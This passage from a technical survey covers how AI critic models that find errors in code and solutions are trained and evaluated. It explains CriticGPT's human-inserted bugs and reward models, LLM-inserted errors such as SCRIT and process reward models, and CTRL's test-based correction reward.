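Each error inserted into a medical note had to contradict at least two other parts of the note, and the student had to justify it in writing. CriticGPT's contractors had a rule that made bugs hard to find, but no equivalent requirement. Requiring contradictions makes errors possible to prove, because a reader who suspects the diagnosis can check it against the symptoms and test results elsewhere in the note. It also excludes errors that contradict nothing else in the note, such as a wrong drug dose when the note never mentions the patient's weight.

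Two doctors checked 569 of the 925 texts in the test set without seeing the answers. They correctly judged whether a text contained an error in 80% and 72% of cases, and identified the right sentence, or correctly reported that there was none, in 66% and 67%. Someone who called every text in the full test set error-free would score 49% on both measures. The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 70% at detecting errors and 66% at locating them on the full set. It came close to the doctors at locating errors, though they checked only part of that set. These scores combine exam questions and hospital notes, so they don't show how hard the students' errors were by themselves.

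Here too, the answer key counts the 244 hospital notes that the students left alone as correct. Ben Abacha and colleagues cite a survey in which one in five patients who had read a clinical note reported finding a mistake, and 40% of those patients considered the mistake serious. Patients can be wrong about this, but some of the untouched notes may well contain natural errors, and a model that found one would lose points for it.

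*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) compares its approach to CriticGPT's but has a model write the first draft. One of its five datasets, GPQA Diamond Plus, uses 198 very difficult science questions. A model drafted a flawed solution to each, and 20 experts, 17 with PhDs, reviewed the drafts with instructions to keep the flaws subtle. They changed 165 drafts and accepted 33 as they were.

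People therefore still did much of the work, although the count doesn't show how much they changed. The later conference version, *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), lists these as "expert-written flawed solutions". That label overstates the experts' role, since all of the solutions began as model drafts and one in six was left unchanged.

In a step-by-step solution, a wrong value in the third step makes every later step that uses it wrong too. A critic could then correctly object to the sixth step without having found the original error, a problem that matters less in short code. Recchia and colleagues therefore ask the critic for the first error, and another language model decides whether the critic's answer matches the expert's.

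Recchia and colleagues have no human baseline for this task. They gave OpenAI's o3 model both the correct and the flawed version of each solution and measured how often it agreed with the solution's author about where the first error was. This checks whether the answer key is consistent when the correct solution is available, but not how often a second expert would find the flaw without it. They also acknowledge that deliberate flaws may be artificial, even when specialists have edited each one.

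## Reward models built from comparisons of critiques, 2024

To turn descriptions of inserted bugs into a reward, OpenAI's CriticGPT team had contractors compare critiques of the tampered code and fitted a reward model to their rankings. The team then trained the critic to write critiques that this model scored highly.

### Four critiques at a time

Contractors read four critiques of the same answer side by side and rated each from 1 to 7 on six questions. For tampered code, models wrote three of the critiques, and the fourth, called the "gold" critique, consisted of the contractor's own descriptions of the bugs. The table shows how a contractor who had inserted the wrong divisor into the averaging function might rate the gold critique and Critiques A, B and C. This contractor has checked every claim and considers the missing case described in Critique B a real but minor problem.

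| Question (meaning of a 7) | Gold | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it point out the inserted bug? (definitely) | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Does it miss any clear and severe problem? (none missed) | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Does it contain a nitpick? (yes) | 1 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Does it contain an invented problem? (yes) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| How concise is it? (very) | 6 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| How good is it overall, relative to the others? (the best) | 7 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

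McAleese and colleagues compared critiques because people rate more consistently within one comparison than across tasks. One contractor may give a critique a 5 and another may give it a 3, but both may still prefer it to a second critique.

They asked several questions because a critique can be useful without being entirely true. In their example, one critique correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim, while another raises two minor quibbles and makes no mistakes. Separate questions let contractors record both the first critique's usefulness and its error. For the overall rating, the instructions told contractors to favour critiques that were accurate, comprehensive and concise and that avoided nitpicks, but the rating was still subjective.

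### From rankings to a reward

The reward model learned to predict only the overall ranking. The team used the other ratings to evaluate critics. For most of the project, they measured progress mainly by critique-bug inclusion (CBI), the rating in the table's first row.

In the example, the four overall ratings produce six pairs. McAleese and colleagues don't state their loss function, but the standard one, introduced earlier, is -log σ(d), where d is the higher-rated critique's score minus the lower-rated one's. Suppose an early version of the reward model gives the confident Critique C a score of 1.8 and Critique B a score of 1.0. The contractor rated B higher, so d is 1.0 - 1.8 = -0.8. The model's probability for the contractor's choice is σ(-0.8), or 31%, and the loss is 1.17. Training raises B's score and lowers C's. If the scores become 1.5 for B and 1.0 for C, the probability rises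 to 62% and the loss falls to 0.47.

This loss depends only on the order of the ratings, so a 7 against a 6 counts as much as a 7 against a 1. The absolute level of the scores also has no effect, so adding 10 to the score of every critique of the same code would not change the loss.

The critic then trained with PPO on the questions and answers from the comparison data. It wrote a new critique of each answer and received the reward model's score as its reward. The critic, the reward model and ChatGPT all started from the same checkpoint. The reward model trained on all the critique comparisons, plus as much of ChatGPT's ordinary comparison data as the compute budget allowed.

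The contractor had the bug description while rating, but the reward model doesn't receive one, because the team also ran it on answers whose flaws nobody had described. To score Critique C correctly, it must infer from the code that the caller's list is safe. The reference bug therefore improves the reward model's training labels, but the reward is still not a direct check on whether the critic found the bug.

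### What the description does for the raters

Contractors agreed most on whether a critique named the inserted bug, but they often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall. They disagreed most about critiques of low-rated ChatGPT code that came with no bug description, and much less about critiques of tampered code that came with one. The team published these results as charts and did not give the figures in the text.

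The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the description that comes with tampered code, because tampered code also always contains a definite flaw, whereas raters may mark ordinary code down for vaguer reasons. The team also broke ties at random, so agreement would look low wherever contractors gave many equal ratings. A cleaner test would have two groups rate critiques of the same tampered code and give the description to only one group.

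Noisy rankings also make the reward weaker. If raters pick the better of two critiques with probability p, the standard loss is lowest when the two scores differ by

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The better critique's reward is higher than the worse one's by 2.2 if raters are right 90% of the time, and by 0.4 if they are right 60% of the time. With the noisier raters, the critic would gain less than a fifth as much reward for writing the better critique, while the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model would stay the same.

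McAleese and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method to see what it contributes, and found that critics trained without tampered answers did much worse. They suspect this was because the lower agreement produced a worse reward model.

The ablation supports tampering, but less firmly than a human evaluation would. GPT-4 did the grading, using the same questions as the contractors, and it may share the critics' blind spots because it belongs to the same model family. The team gives no figures and doesn't say whether it replaced the tampered data with more unmodified data. Tampered answers made up over half of the total by the rough count above, so some of the damage may have come from having less data.

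Another experiment tested natural errors more directly. The ChatGPT model in most of the comparisons had trained on far more data and compute than CriticGPT, so the team trained a version of ChatGPT with a budget closer to CriticGPT's. On reported bugs, which ChatGPT had made and a rater had already caught, CriticGPT had higher precision and recall than this version, even without the search described below. Training on critique data, most of it about inserted bugs, therefore improved critiques of natural bugs more than training on ordinary ChatGPT data did.

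### Force Sampling Beam Search

Reinforcement learning made the critic cautious. Its claims became much more precise, but on reported bugs its critiques could be less comprehensive than those of the fully trained ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues attribute this shortfall to the critic's caution and its smaller training budget.

To recover some recall without retraining, they searched over possible critiques when using the critic. A CriticGPT critique consists of quotations from the code, each followed by a comment. The search, which they call Force Sampling Beam Search, works as follows:

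1. The program writes the marker that opens a quotation, which forces the critic to pick a passage and comment on it. It samples four continuations.
2. The reward model scores the four critiques, and the program keeps the best two.
3. The program removes the end marker from each, along with any closing paragraph that quotes nothing, and opens another quotation. It samples four continuations of each critique.
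4. It repeats the scoring and extension until it has completed four rounds.

The first round produces 4 critiques and each of the other three produces 2 × 4 = 8, for a total of 28. The program then picks the one with the highest value of

$$\text{reward model score} + \lambda \times \text{number of quotations}$$

The number λ, which the paper calls the length modifier, sets how much an additional comment is worth. Suppose the search produced three critiques of the averaging function, with the scores in the second column.

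| Comments in the critique | Score | Total if λ = 0 | Total if λ = 0.3 | Total if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | **2.0** | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| A and B | 1.9 | 1.9 | **2.5** | 3.9 |
| A, B and C | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.1 | **4.2** |

With λ at 0, the search returns only the comment about the wrong divisor. At 0.3 it adds the comment about the missing case, and at 1 it also adds the one about the invented deletion. An additional comment raises the total score if it lowers the reward model's score by less than λ. The bonus is the same for true and false comments, so precision depends entirely on how heavily the reward model penalizes false ones.

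The team tried four settings, which produced between two and five quotations on average. In their main results, "CriticGPT" means the critic after reinforcement learning plus search, at the setting that averages four quotations. Running the search on ChatGPT with the same reward model made its critiques more comprehensive but never very precise, so search alone doesn't replace the training.

McAleese and colleagues didn't know which setting would be best for RLHF. To find out, they would have had to collect human ratings with critics at each setting and train a model on each set of ratings, which they considered too expensive.

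The search also forces every critique to start with a quotation from the code, which could lead the critic to invent flaws in correct code. The two main test sets contained only code with known bugs, so they can't be used to measure how often this happens.

### Results on inserted and reported bugs

Contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on tampered code kept out of training. They preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 62.8% of the time (63% in the paper's abstract) on reported bugs, with ties counting as half. The raters judged blind and could see the original bug description.

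The published interval, 60.5% to 65.1%, is a 69% confidence interval. The more common 95% interval would be about twice as wide, roughly 58% to 67%, so the preference is still clear. The models were compared with typical OpenAI contractors, and the team expects that some people could outperform the models.

Reported bugs are also easier for people to catch, so the smaller margin on them doesn't necessarily mean that CriticGPT had trouble with natural errors.

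Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to prompted ChatGPT's 62.7% of the time, almost the same rate at which they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those written by contractors. This suggests that ChatGPT, with no special training as a critic, was about level with the contractors on these bugs.

The team also gave CriticGPT's critiques as drafts to contractors, who often deleted some of the comments and less often added their own. Raters preferred the edited critiques to those of unaided contractors 60.4% of the time, which OpenAI's announcement rounded to 60%. The edited critiques were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's alone, but they contained fewer nitpicks and invented problems. Unaided contractors' critiques had the fewest of both. At a given level of comprehensiveness, people working with CriticGPT made fewer spurious claims than the models did at any search setting.

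McAleese and colleagues also compared critique training with additional pre-training compute, the computation used to train a model before any fine-tuning. They trained critics of several sizes and plotted how often each missed the inserted bug. Larger models missed fewer bugs even without critique training. Extending that trend, they estimated that prompted ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much pre-training compute to match the critic after reinforcement learning.

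*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* calls its estimate of the compute saved by training a naive extrapolation. The estimate also favors CriticGPT, because the test bugs came from the same procedure as most of its training data and the measure counts missed bugs but not false alarms. A critic that had learned what contractors' bugs look like would score well on it. The estimate doesn't show how much compute the training saves on natural errors.

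### "Flawless" answers and competition problems

The team also ran the critic on a large part of ChatGPT's training data, using only answers that a first rater had called "flawless", most of them unrelated to code. They sampled one critique per answer, without search. When a critique identified a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% received similarly poor ratings.

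The 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, while the 6% covers both flagged and unflagged answers, so the figures don't show that the critic is four times as good as a second opinion. If the critic flagged half of all the answers, the flaws it found would affect 12% of them, and if it flagged a quarter, they would affect 6%, the same share as the second contractors found. The paper doesn't report how many answers the critic flagged.

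The contractors may also have accepted some false claims, since nobody had an answer key. Still, the critic found hundreds of errors in data that a person had approved, most of them outside the field it was trained on. In the other 76% of flagged cases, its critique didn't lead to a substantially lower rating.

When the team started with the answers whose critiques the reward model scored highest, contractors were more likely to find a real problem and less likely to encounter an invented one. This benefit isn't guaranteed, because ranking critiques of the same answer doesn't directly train a model to compare scores across different answers.

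Critiques made no significant difference in the one experiment that tested human judgement objectively. For difficult competition programming problems, the team sampled ChatGPT many times and collected pairs of solutions in which one passed the tests and the other failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution and couldn't run the code. Some also had a critique of each solution.

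McAleese and colleagues think this was because they had used a lot of computation to find the solutions and very little to criticize them. The critic was an early version without search and wrote only one critique per solution. The result may therefore not apply to the final CriticGPT, which they didn't test this way. But the task is close to a critic's intended use, because contractors had to choose the better answer rather than just mention a known bug. Elsewhere, the team assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better training data and so to better models. They concede that critics could also introduce their own biases into the ratings.

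OpenAI said in June 2024 that it was beginning to bring "CriticGPT‑like models" into its rating process. In December 2025, Trębacz and colleagues wrote that CriticGPT had been designed for simpler tasks and "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". Their later code reviewer can search a whole repository and run code. Inside OpenAI, code authors make changes in response to 52.7% of its comments.

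### Preferences without contractors, 2024 to 2026

Other researchers still trained models on better and worse critiques but tried to use fewer paid raters. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which introduced CTRL, argues that CriticGPT and similar critics are hard to scale because they depend on human annotation.

Many of these projects also dropped the separate reward model in favour of direct preference optimization (DPO), which *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes as much easier to implement. DPO trains the critic on pairs of critiques directly, with the loss

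$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(c_{\text{better}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c_{\text{better}} \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(c_{\text{worse}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c_{\text{worse}} \mid x)}\right)$$

Here x is the question with its answer. This loss replaces the reward model's score in the earlier pairwise loss with a measure of how much more likely the critic π_θ is to write a critique than π_ref, a frozen copy of its starting version. The constant β controls how far the critic may drift from that copy. DPO does not produce a separate reward model, so a search like CriticGPT's would need another source of scores.

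The closest relative of CriticGPT's design comes from Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *Critic-V*, who applied it to questions about images. GPT-4o inserted one to five false details into a correct answer, and three other models wrote critiques of the result. The team ranked the critiques by the overlap between G, the set of inserted errors, and C, the set of errors the critique named, plus a weighted quality score from GPT-4o. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index:

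$$\frac{|G \cap C|}{|G| + |C| - |G \cap C|}$$

A critique that finds two of three inserted errors and makes no other claims scores 2 / (3 + 2 - 2) = 0.67. If it makes two other claims, it scores 2 / (3 + 4 - 2) = 0.4. Padding therefore lowers the score, which it wouldn't do under CBI alone. But the index also counts every natural error a critique reports as padding. For the averaging function, adding the true complaint from Critique B to Critique A cuts its score from 1 to 0.5. A contractor can give credit for such a complaint, but here the credit can only come from GPT-4o's part of the score.

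Zhang and colleagues report that Qwen2-VL-7B improved on seven of eight benchmarks when it read their critic's critiques. Its score rose from 61.4% to 73.2% on MathVista, a mathematics benchmark, but fell from 60.7% to 56.2% on MMStar. These scores measure the revised answers, so we can't determine from them whether a human ranking would have trained a better critic.

*Retrieval is Not Enough* (2025) reduces labeling work further by treating a stronger model's critique as better than a weaker model's, so nobody has to read either one. But the label is wrong whenever the weaker model's critique is better, and the critic may just learn to write in the stronger model's style.

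A ranking of whole critiques also does not show which comment made one critique better than another. *IF-CRITIC* (2025) addresses this for instructions with several requirements, where a critique has a separate segment for each requirement. It compares the critic's own attempts with an expert critique. Any attempt with a wrong verdict becomes the worse critique in a pair, and the better one is the same attempt with only the wrong segments replaced. Training can then focus on the segments where the verdicts differ.

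*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) and *EnGRICH* (2026) instead learn what a good critique contains from a limited set of human critiques, then apply that to data labeled only with which answer is better.

The most useful comparison is in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025), which trained the same five critics in two ways. In the first, a large model, Qwen-2.5-72B, judged which of two critiques was better, and the critic learned from these preferences through DPO. In the second, Qwen-2.5-72B compared revised answers with the originals, and critiques whose revisions won more often earned more reward. The table gives the percentage of revised answers that GPT-4 preferred to the originals in the final test, counting ties as half.

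| Critic | Before training | Trained on critique preferences | Trained on revised answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 70.8 | 72.3 | 81.1 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 73.5 | 73.5 | 81.9 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 75.8 | 72.9 | 84.3 |
| Auto-J-13B | 69.7 | 74.2 | 78.8 |
| UltraCM-13B | 63.6 | 73.8 | 78.8 |

Models that revised their answers without a critique scored 72.6, so the critics trained on preferences were hardly better than no critic. In mathematics, preference training made four of the five critics worse.

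The measure favours the critics trained on revised answers, because it nearly matches their reward. But they also led on tests with answer keys. On the MATH benchmark, revisions based on the LLaMA-3-8B critic's feedback were right 25.4% of the time before training, 21.9% after preference training and 32.3% after training on revised answers. The two methods also used different loss functions, so the difference in reward may not explain the whole gap.

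These results don't show that rewarding revisions works better than CriticGPT's design. The preferences came from a model that was given no description of a known flaw, and the critic was trained on them without a reward model or search. McAleese and colleagues' ablation suggests that rankings made without a reference bug are a poor signal even when people provide them. OpenAI kept its data private because it came from real ChatGPT training, so outside researchers can't repeat the original experiment.

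Yu and colleagues also had people judge the LLaMA-3-8B critics on 200 answers. The judges preferred the critiques from training on revised answers 38% of the time and those from preference training 29.5%, with the rest tied. The margin was wider for the resulting revisions, at 47.5% to 27%. The critiques from preference training were often more thorough, but their suggestions were vaguer and they sometimes misidentified what was wrong.

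## Errors inserted by language models, from January 2025

For a few cents, a prompted language model can break code and describe the flaw, as OpenAI's contractors did. Since 2025, researchers have used prompted models to make training data for critics, models that score reasoning steps, and agents that repair software. The errors are cheap, but it is less clear how much a critic learns from them.

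### How a prompt replaces the contractor

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Start from a correct answer.
2. Prompt a model to insert one error, usually of a named type.
3. Confirm that the edited answer is wrong.
4. Keep the location and description of the error as the training label.

In *Tricky²*, Granger, Khati and colleagues (2026) used such a prompt to build a benchmark of buggy programs. The prompt describes the model as an expert software engineer and requests exactly one new bug from a list of types: input and output, variables and data, logic and conditions, loops, or functions. The model must leave existing bugs, comments and formatting unchanged, add no comments, and return the edited file with the bug's type and the character positions of the edit. For example, a model given the averaging function and told to add a variable error might replace `positives` with `numbers`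 in the last line and return the position of that word.

GPT-5 and a smaller open model, OpenAI-oss-20b, each edited every program, using one call per program, which produced 8,808 buggy programs in C++, Java and Python. Of these, 2,722 were made from corrected programs. The rest were made from programs that already contained a human bug, because the team wanted to study how human and inserted bugs interact. In a small trial, a model repaired programs with both kinds of bug less often than programs with only one kind, and it repaired none of the C++ programs with both. Some of this difference is expected because two bugs take more work to fix than one.

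Training a critic also requires a description of the inserted error. The prompt in *LEMMA* (2025), written for mathematics, tells the model to act as a careless student and make a plausible error of a given type. The model must continue to a wrong final answer without correcting itself, then explain the error. A program can easily check that the answer is wrong by comparing it with the reference.

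A model that is free to insert any error may insert the same few repeatedly. To avoid this, *VersaPRM* (2025) offered two randomly chosen error types in each prompt and let the model pick one. This method produced 73,829 wrong steps.

The confirmation step varies most. Granger and colleagues had test cases for every problem but checked only that each edited program compiled or, for Python, parsed. They acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee a plausible or working program. The check also allows harmless edits like BugLab's, such as changing `n > 0` to `n >= 1` in the averaging function when the lists hold only whole numbers.

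*SWE-smith* (2025), a method for training repair agents, keeps only edits that make a test fail. It kept 56% of 31,950 candidates when a model modified an existing function and 35% of 11,908 when a model rewrote one from scratch. Projects whose tests covered less of the code tended to lose more candidates, so some of the rejected edits were probably real bugs that the existing tests missed.

*StructReward* (2026) has a model rewrite exactly one step of a correct step-by-step solution, and a program confirms that nothing else changed. That check doesn't establish that the new step is wrong. The later steps still follow from the original one, so a detector could learn to look for the mismatch between them and the new step without understanding the mistake.

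### What an inserted error costs

Granger and colleagues do not report token use, but several other projects do. For hardware designs, *BugGen 2.0* (2026) used 4,170 to 8,310 tokens per accepted bug, including failed attempts. For ordinary software, *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) reports 4,460 to 10,230 tokens per bug when a model modifies existing code and 34,920 to 62,820 when it rewrites the code. The paper's own method, which draws on bugs that programmers fixed in the past, used 17,450. The highest figure in the comparison was 2.29 million.

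Li, Luo and Du (2024) give the clearest cost estimate in *FG-PRM*, which deals with mathematics. They estimated that 12,000 examples from GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet would cost over $400, or at least 3.3 cents each. They considered this too expensive and used the open model Llama-3-70B.

Exactly how much this saves over OpenAI's tampering is unknown, but at a hypothetical wage of $20 an hour, 3.3 cents pays for about six seconds of a contractor's time.

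### SCRIT: three kinds of critique compared

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, tested whether cheap errors make good training data. Their method, SCRIT, fine-tunes a model on critiques it has written itself. Using Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose model with 72 billion parameters, they compared three ways of writing those critiques for the same mathematics problems:

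- **Direct.** The model reads a problem and a solution and critiques the solution without help.
- **Inserted bugs.** The model puts an error into a correct solution, then critiques and corrects the result.
- **Contrastive.** The model critiques a solution with a correct solution to the same problem in view.

Seven other models had written the solutions, so the errors in the direct and contrastive critiques were natural ones.

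The weakness of direct critiques is what the team calls rubber-stamping, in which the model approves wrong steps without understanding them. A reference solution is meant to prevent this. The model writes a contrastive critique in four stages, which would look like this for the averaging function:

1. It analyses the reference solution for key ideas and likely pitfalls. Here it might note that the sum and the count must cover the same numbers.
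2. It checks the other solution step by step and stops at the first error, which is the wrong divisor in the last line.
3. It states whether the solution is correct and where the first error is.
4. It writes a correction that keeps everything before the error and fixes the rest.

The team then removed the reference, so that the critic learned to write the same critique from only the problem and the solution. Like tampering, this method gives the labeller knowledge that the critic lacks, but nobody has to insert an error. The reference is less helpful if it contains errors itself. For example, a reference function that also failed on a list with no positive numbers would not draw attention to that case.

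Even with a reference, the model sometimes marked every step correct and then marked the final answer wrong because it differed from the reference. To remove such critiques, the team added a self-validation filter. The model checked each correction for errors without the reference, and the team discarded the critique if the model found any.

Of 665,000 pairs of problems and solutions, 342,000 (51.4%) passed the filter. The pass rate was 91.8% for grade-school problems and 27.1% for olympiad problems, so filtering left the data with a larger share of easy problems. After balancing right and wrong solutions, the team had 170,000 training examples.

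The filter relies on the same unaided judgement that tends to approve too readily, so it must have let some bad critiques through. But it still helped. In a smaller run with 10,000 examples, removing it lowered the critic's score for locating errors from 40.2 to 37.2, slightly below the untrained model's 37.8.

One of the two measures Tang and colleagues used was critique-correction accuracy, the percentage of cases in which the correction the critic writes at the end of its critique reaches the right answer. They averaged it over three test sets: one with only wrong solutions, one with a mixture of right and wrong solutions, and one with the base model's own solutions.

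The second measure is an F1 score for locating errors that people had marked in model-written solutions. It isn't the F1 of precision and recall described earlier but

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

where a is the share of wrong solutions in which the critic finds the first error and b is the share of right solutions that it accepts. A critic that approves everything has an a of 0 and therefore scores 0. The team allowed the critic to be one step off but also required a correction with the right answer.

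| Training data | Critique-correction accuracy (%) | Locating errors (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 53.0 | 37.8 |
| Direct critiques | 55.1 | 38.7 |
| Critiques of inserted bugs | 49.0 | Unstable |
| Contrastive critiques | 58.3 | 45.1 |

Most of the gain from contrastive training came from the set with only wrong solutions, where accuracy rose from 39.7% to 50.0%. On the base model's own solutions, it rose only from 61.7% to 62.9%. OpenAI's o1-mini, a stronger reasoning model of the time, averaged 61.0% over the three sets.

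A critic trained on inserted bugs scored four points lower than the untrained critic. Its accuracy fell as the team added training data, while that of a contrastively trained critic kept improving.

### Why the inserted bugs hurt

Tang and colleagues blame the bugs themselves. In the examples they read, the model's bugs were simple and repetitive, mostly basic arithmetic slips and confused variables. In one, the model misapplied an elementary property of absolute values, and in another it used the wrong price range. Natural errors in hard problems are more varied and often concern the approach.

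The diagnosis fits the decline that came with more data, since a critic trained on thousands of similar bugs may learn to look for little else. But it rests on case studies. The team didn't count the types of bug or test whether harder or more varied bugs would have reversed the result.

Another possible cause is that training on inserted bugs gives the critic little practice at writing new arguments. To correct an inserted bug, the critic only has to undo one change in an otherwise correct solution, but a natural wrong solution may need a new argument from the error onwards. Critique-correction accuracy would then fall even if the critic still noticed errors. It's unclear from the published averages whether this happened, because the team doesn't break down this critic's results by test set.

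The direct critic is a better comparison than the contrastive one for judging the effect of insertion. In both the direct and inserted-bug methods, the model critiqued the solution without a reference, so the methods differed mainly in the source of the error. The gap between them is 6.1 points. The 9.3-point gap between contrastive critiques and inserted bugs also includes the benefit of the reference.

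The experiment covers one inserter, one prompt and one subject. Tang and colleagues cite CriticGPT as the precedent for their inserted-bug method, but their version had no human inserters, no check against an existing critic and no reward model. The result is therefore evidence against one simple way of inserting errors, and only weak evidence about tampering by people.

Other papers report similar problems outside critique training. *BugPilot* (2025) argues that deliberately inserted bugs don't resemble realistic ones, and *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) describes trying and failing to teach small models to correct themselves.

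### Where inserted errors helped

Several groups got better error detectors by training on inserted errors. Most of them trained process reward models, which score each step of a solution but don't write critiques.

*Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) used inserted errors to fill a gap in natural data. The task was solving mathematics problems with images. The team first collected 773,000 examples from their own model's solutions and labelled the steps automatically by having the model continue from each one several times. A step passed if at least one continuation reached the right answer. A step that misreads the image can therefore pass if a later step happens to correct the error.

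The team therefore had Gemini 1.5 Flash describe each image, replace a detail in a correct solution with a similar but false one, and continue the solution from there. This added 302,000 examples. The table shows the solver's accuracy when the process reward model picked the best of 32 solutions.

| Training data for the process reward model | MathVerse | MathVista (geometry) | MathVision |
|---|---|---|---|
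| Both kinds | 55.0 | 87.2 | 35.1 |
| Without inserted errors | 53.9 | 83.2 | 34.5 |
| Without the model's own solutions | 53.0 | 83.0 | 34.2 |

Removing the natural examples hurt more, but there were about two and a half times as many of them. The team didn't replace the inserted errors with an equal number of natural ones, so some of the benefit of the inserted errors may come from having more data.

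Li and colleagues put more work into choosing where to insert each error. They defined six types, including calculation errors, contradictions of earlier steps and invented facts. They first had a model check whether a step could contain a given type of error, since a step with no calculation can't contain a calculation error. They then used a second prompt, with two worked examples, to generate the flawed step. They trained a separate detector for each type.

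These detectors also worked on natural errors, which five experts marked in ChatGPT's solutions. For steps that misstated the question, the new detector reached an F1 of 0.53, compared with 0.39 for a process reward model trained on human labels. Prompted chatbots were still better at spotting false or invented facts.

The team also used the six detectors to pick the best of 64 solutions. The chosen solution was right 94% of the time on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and 57% of the time on the harder MATH benchmark. A single detector trained on the same 12,000 examples per benchmark, but without the type labels, reached 89% and 54%. Training on a much smaller set with human labels gave nearly the same results, 89% and 53%, so the quantity of inserted errors made little difference.

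Li and colleagues credit the fine-grained labels for the gain, but much of it may come from using six specialised models. A single detector trained on all six error types reached only 90% and 54%. It tended to answer "no error" because each type was rare in its training data. The differences are also small. If the team tested on the 100 problems they had sampled from each benchmark, a three-point difference is three problems.

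Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, used a program instead of a language model to insert the errors. The program builds a chain of logical steps, corrupts one according to a template and recalculates the later steps to match. For most error types, a symbolic prover then tests whether the corrupted step still follows from the earlier ones. If it does, the edit is harmless and the example is rejected.

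Errors made this way can be hard to detect. In 100 such chains, GPT-5 identified the first error 57.5% of the time and Gemini 3.1 did so 82.5% of the time. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 examples raised its F1 on natural errors in mathematics from 4.1 to 10.0, and training it on 20,000 raised it to 19.2. Chi and Wang call the signal "weak but nontrivial" and note that their templates limit the variety of errors.

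Critic-V, which uses errors inserted by GPT-4o, remains the main positive example among systems that write critiques, though its evaluation covered only the revised answers. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) instead trains the inserter along with the detector, on the grounds that a fixed distribution of errors can't adapt.

### What "without human labels" means

Tang and colleagues describe SCRIT as working without external supervision, and Li and colleagues say their method needs no human annotation. Both mean that nobody had to write critiques or mark the wrong steps in the training data. Both methods still need correct answers to work from. Li and colleagues started from worked solutions that people had written for MATH, and they list this dependence as a limitation. Granger and colleagues had a corrected version of fewer than half of their buggy programs, so their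 set of programs with only a model-inserted bug is the smaller one.

SCRIT's reference answers came largely from other models. The problem collection Tang and colleagues used had unreliable answers, so they generated new ones with a specialised mathematics model and kept those that a separate reward model scored highly, which left 452,000 of 860,000 problems. People checked a sample of 100 and found that about 85% of the answers were right.

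If that rate holds throughout, roughly 68,000 problems had a wrong reference answer. For those problems, the procedure would label correct solutions as incorrect and then ask the model to find the error in them, using a wrong solution as a guide. Self-validation may have caught some of these cases, but the team doesn't report how many.

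## Rewarding a critique for the correction it produces, from February 2025

SCRIT depended on reference answers, many of which were wrong. Code can be checked with tests instead. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, by Zhihui Xie, Jie Chen and colleagues, introduced CTRL (Critic Training via Reinforcement Learning), which rewards a critic when another model uses its critique to write a program that passes the tests. Akyürek and colleagues had already used a correction reward in 2023, based mostly on word overlap.

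A training step in CTRL works as follows:

1. Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters, writes a program for a competition problem.
2. The critic, which began as a copy of the same model, reads the problem and the program and writes a critique.
3. The reviser, an unchanged Qwen2.5-Coder, rewrites the program with the critique in view.
4. The new program runs on the problem's tests. The critic's reward is 1 if it passes them all and 0 otherwise.

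Each critique contains an analysis, suggestions for improvement and a verdict. The prompt tells the critic not to provide a direct solution. Otherwise the critic could earn the reward by writing the correct program for the reviser to copy.

In symbols, training maximizes

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y')}\;\mathbb{E}_{c \sim Q_\theta(\cdot \mid x,\,y')}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x,\,y',\,c)}\left[R(y)\right]$$

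where x is the problem, y′ the first program, c the critique, y the revised program and R(y) its reward. The critic Q has weights θ, which are the only weights that change. The reviser π can be a black box. The critic never sees test results when it reviews new code.

### Why the reward is noisy

The critic writes c, but the reward depends on y, which the reviser samples. Suppose one critique leads to a passing program 40% of the time and another 30% of the time. The better one will still often earn 0 while the worse one earns 1. If p is a critique's chance of success, the variance of the reward splits into two parts:

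$$\text{Var}(R) = \underbrace{\text{Var}_c(p)}_{\text{differences between critiques}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_c\left[p(1-p)\right]}_{\text{luck in the revision}}$$

If the critic writes these two critiques equally often, the first part is 0.0025 and the second is 0.225, so only about 1% of the variance reflects the quality of the critique. Separating their success rates by two standard errors would take about 180 revisions of each, but CTRL makes only one revision per critique. Training can still work because it averages over a very large number of critiques.

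Xie and colleagues first tried PPO, whose value network has to predict the reward from an unfinished critique. The network had to predict whether a program that another model had yet to write would pass its tests, and its predictions were unstable. The team attributes this to accuracy, completeness and constructiveness all affecting how well a critique works, which makes it hard for the network to link the reward to a particular part of the text.

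They published a curve of the network's average prediction but no test scores for a critic trained with PPO. PPO can be used with a correction reward, as Akyürek and colleagues did, but their reward was graded, so a slightly better revision received a slightly higher reward.
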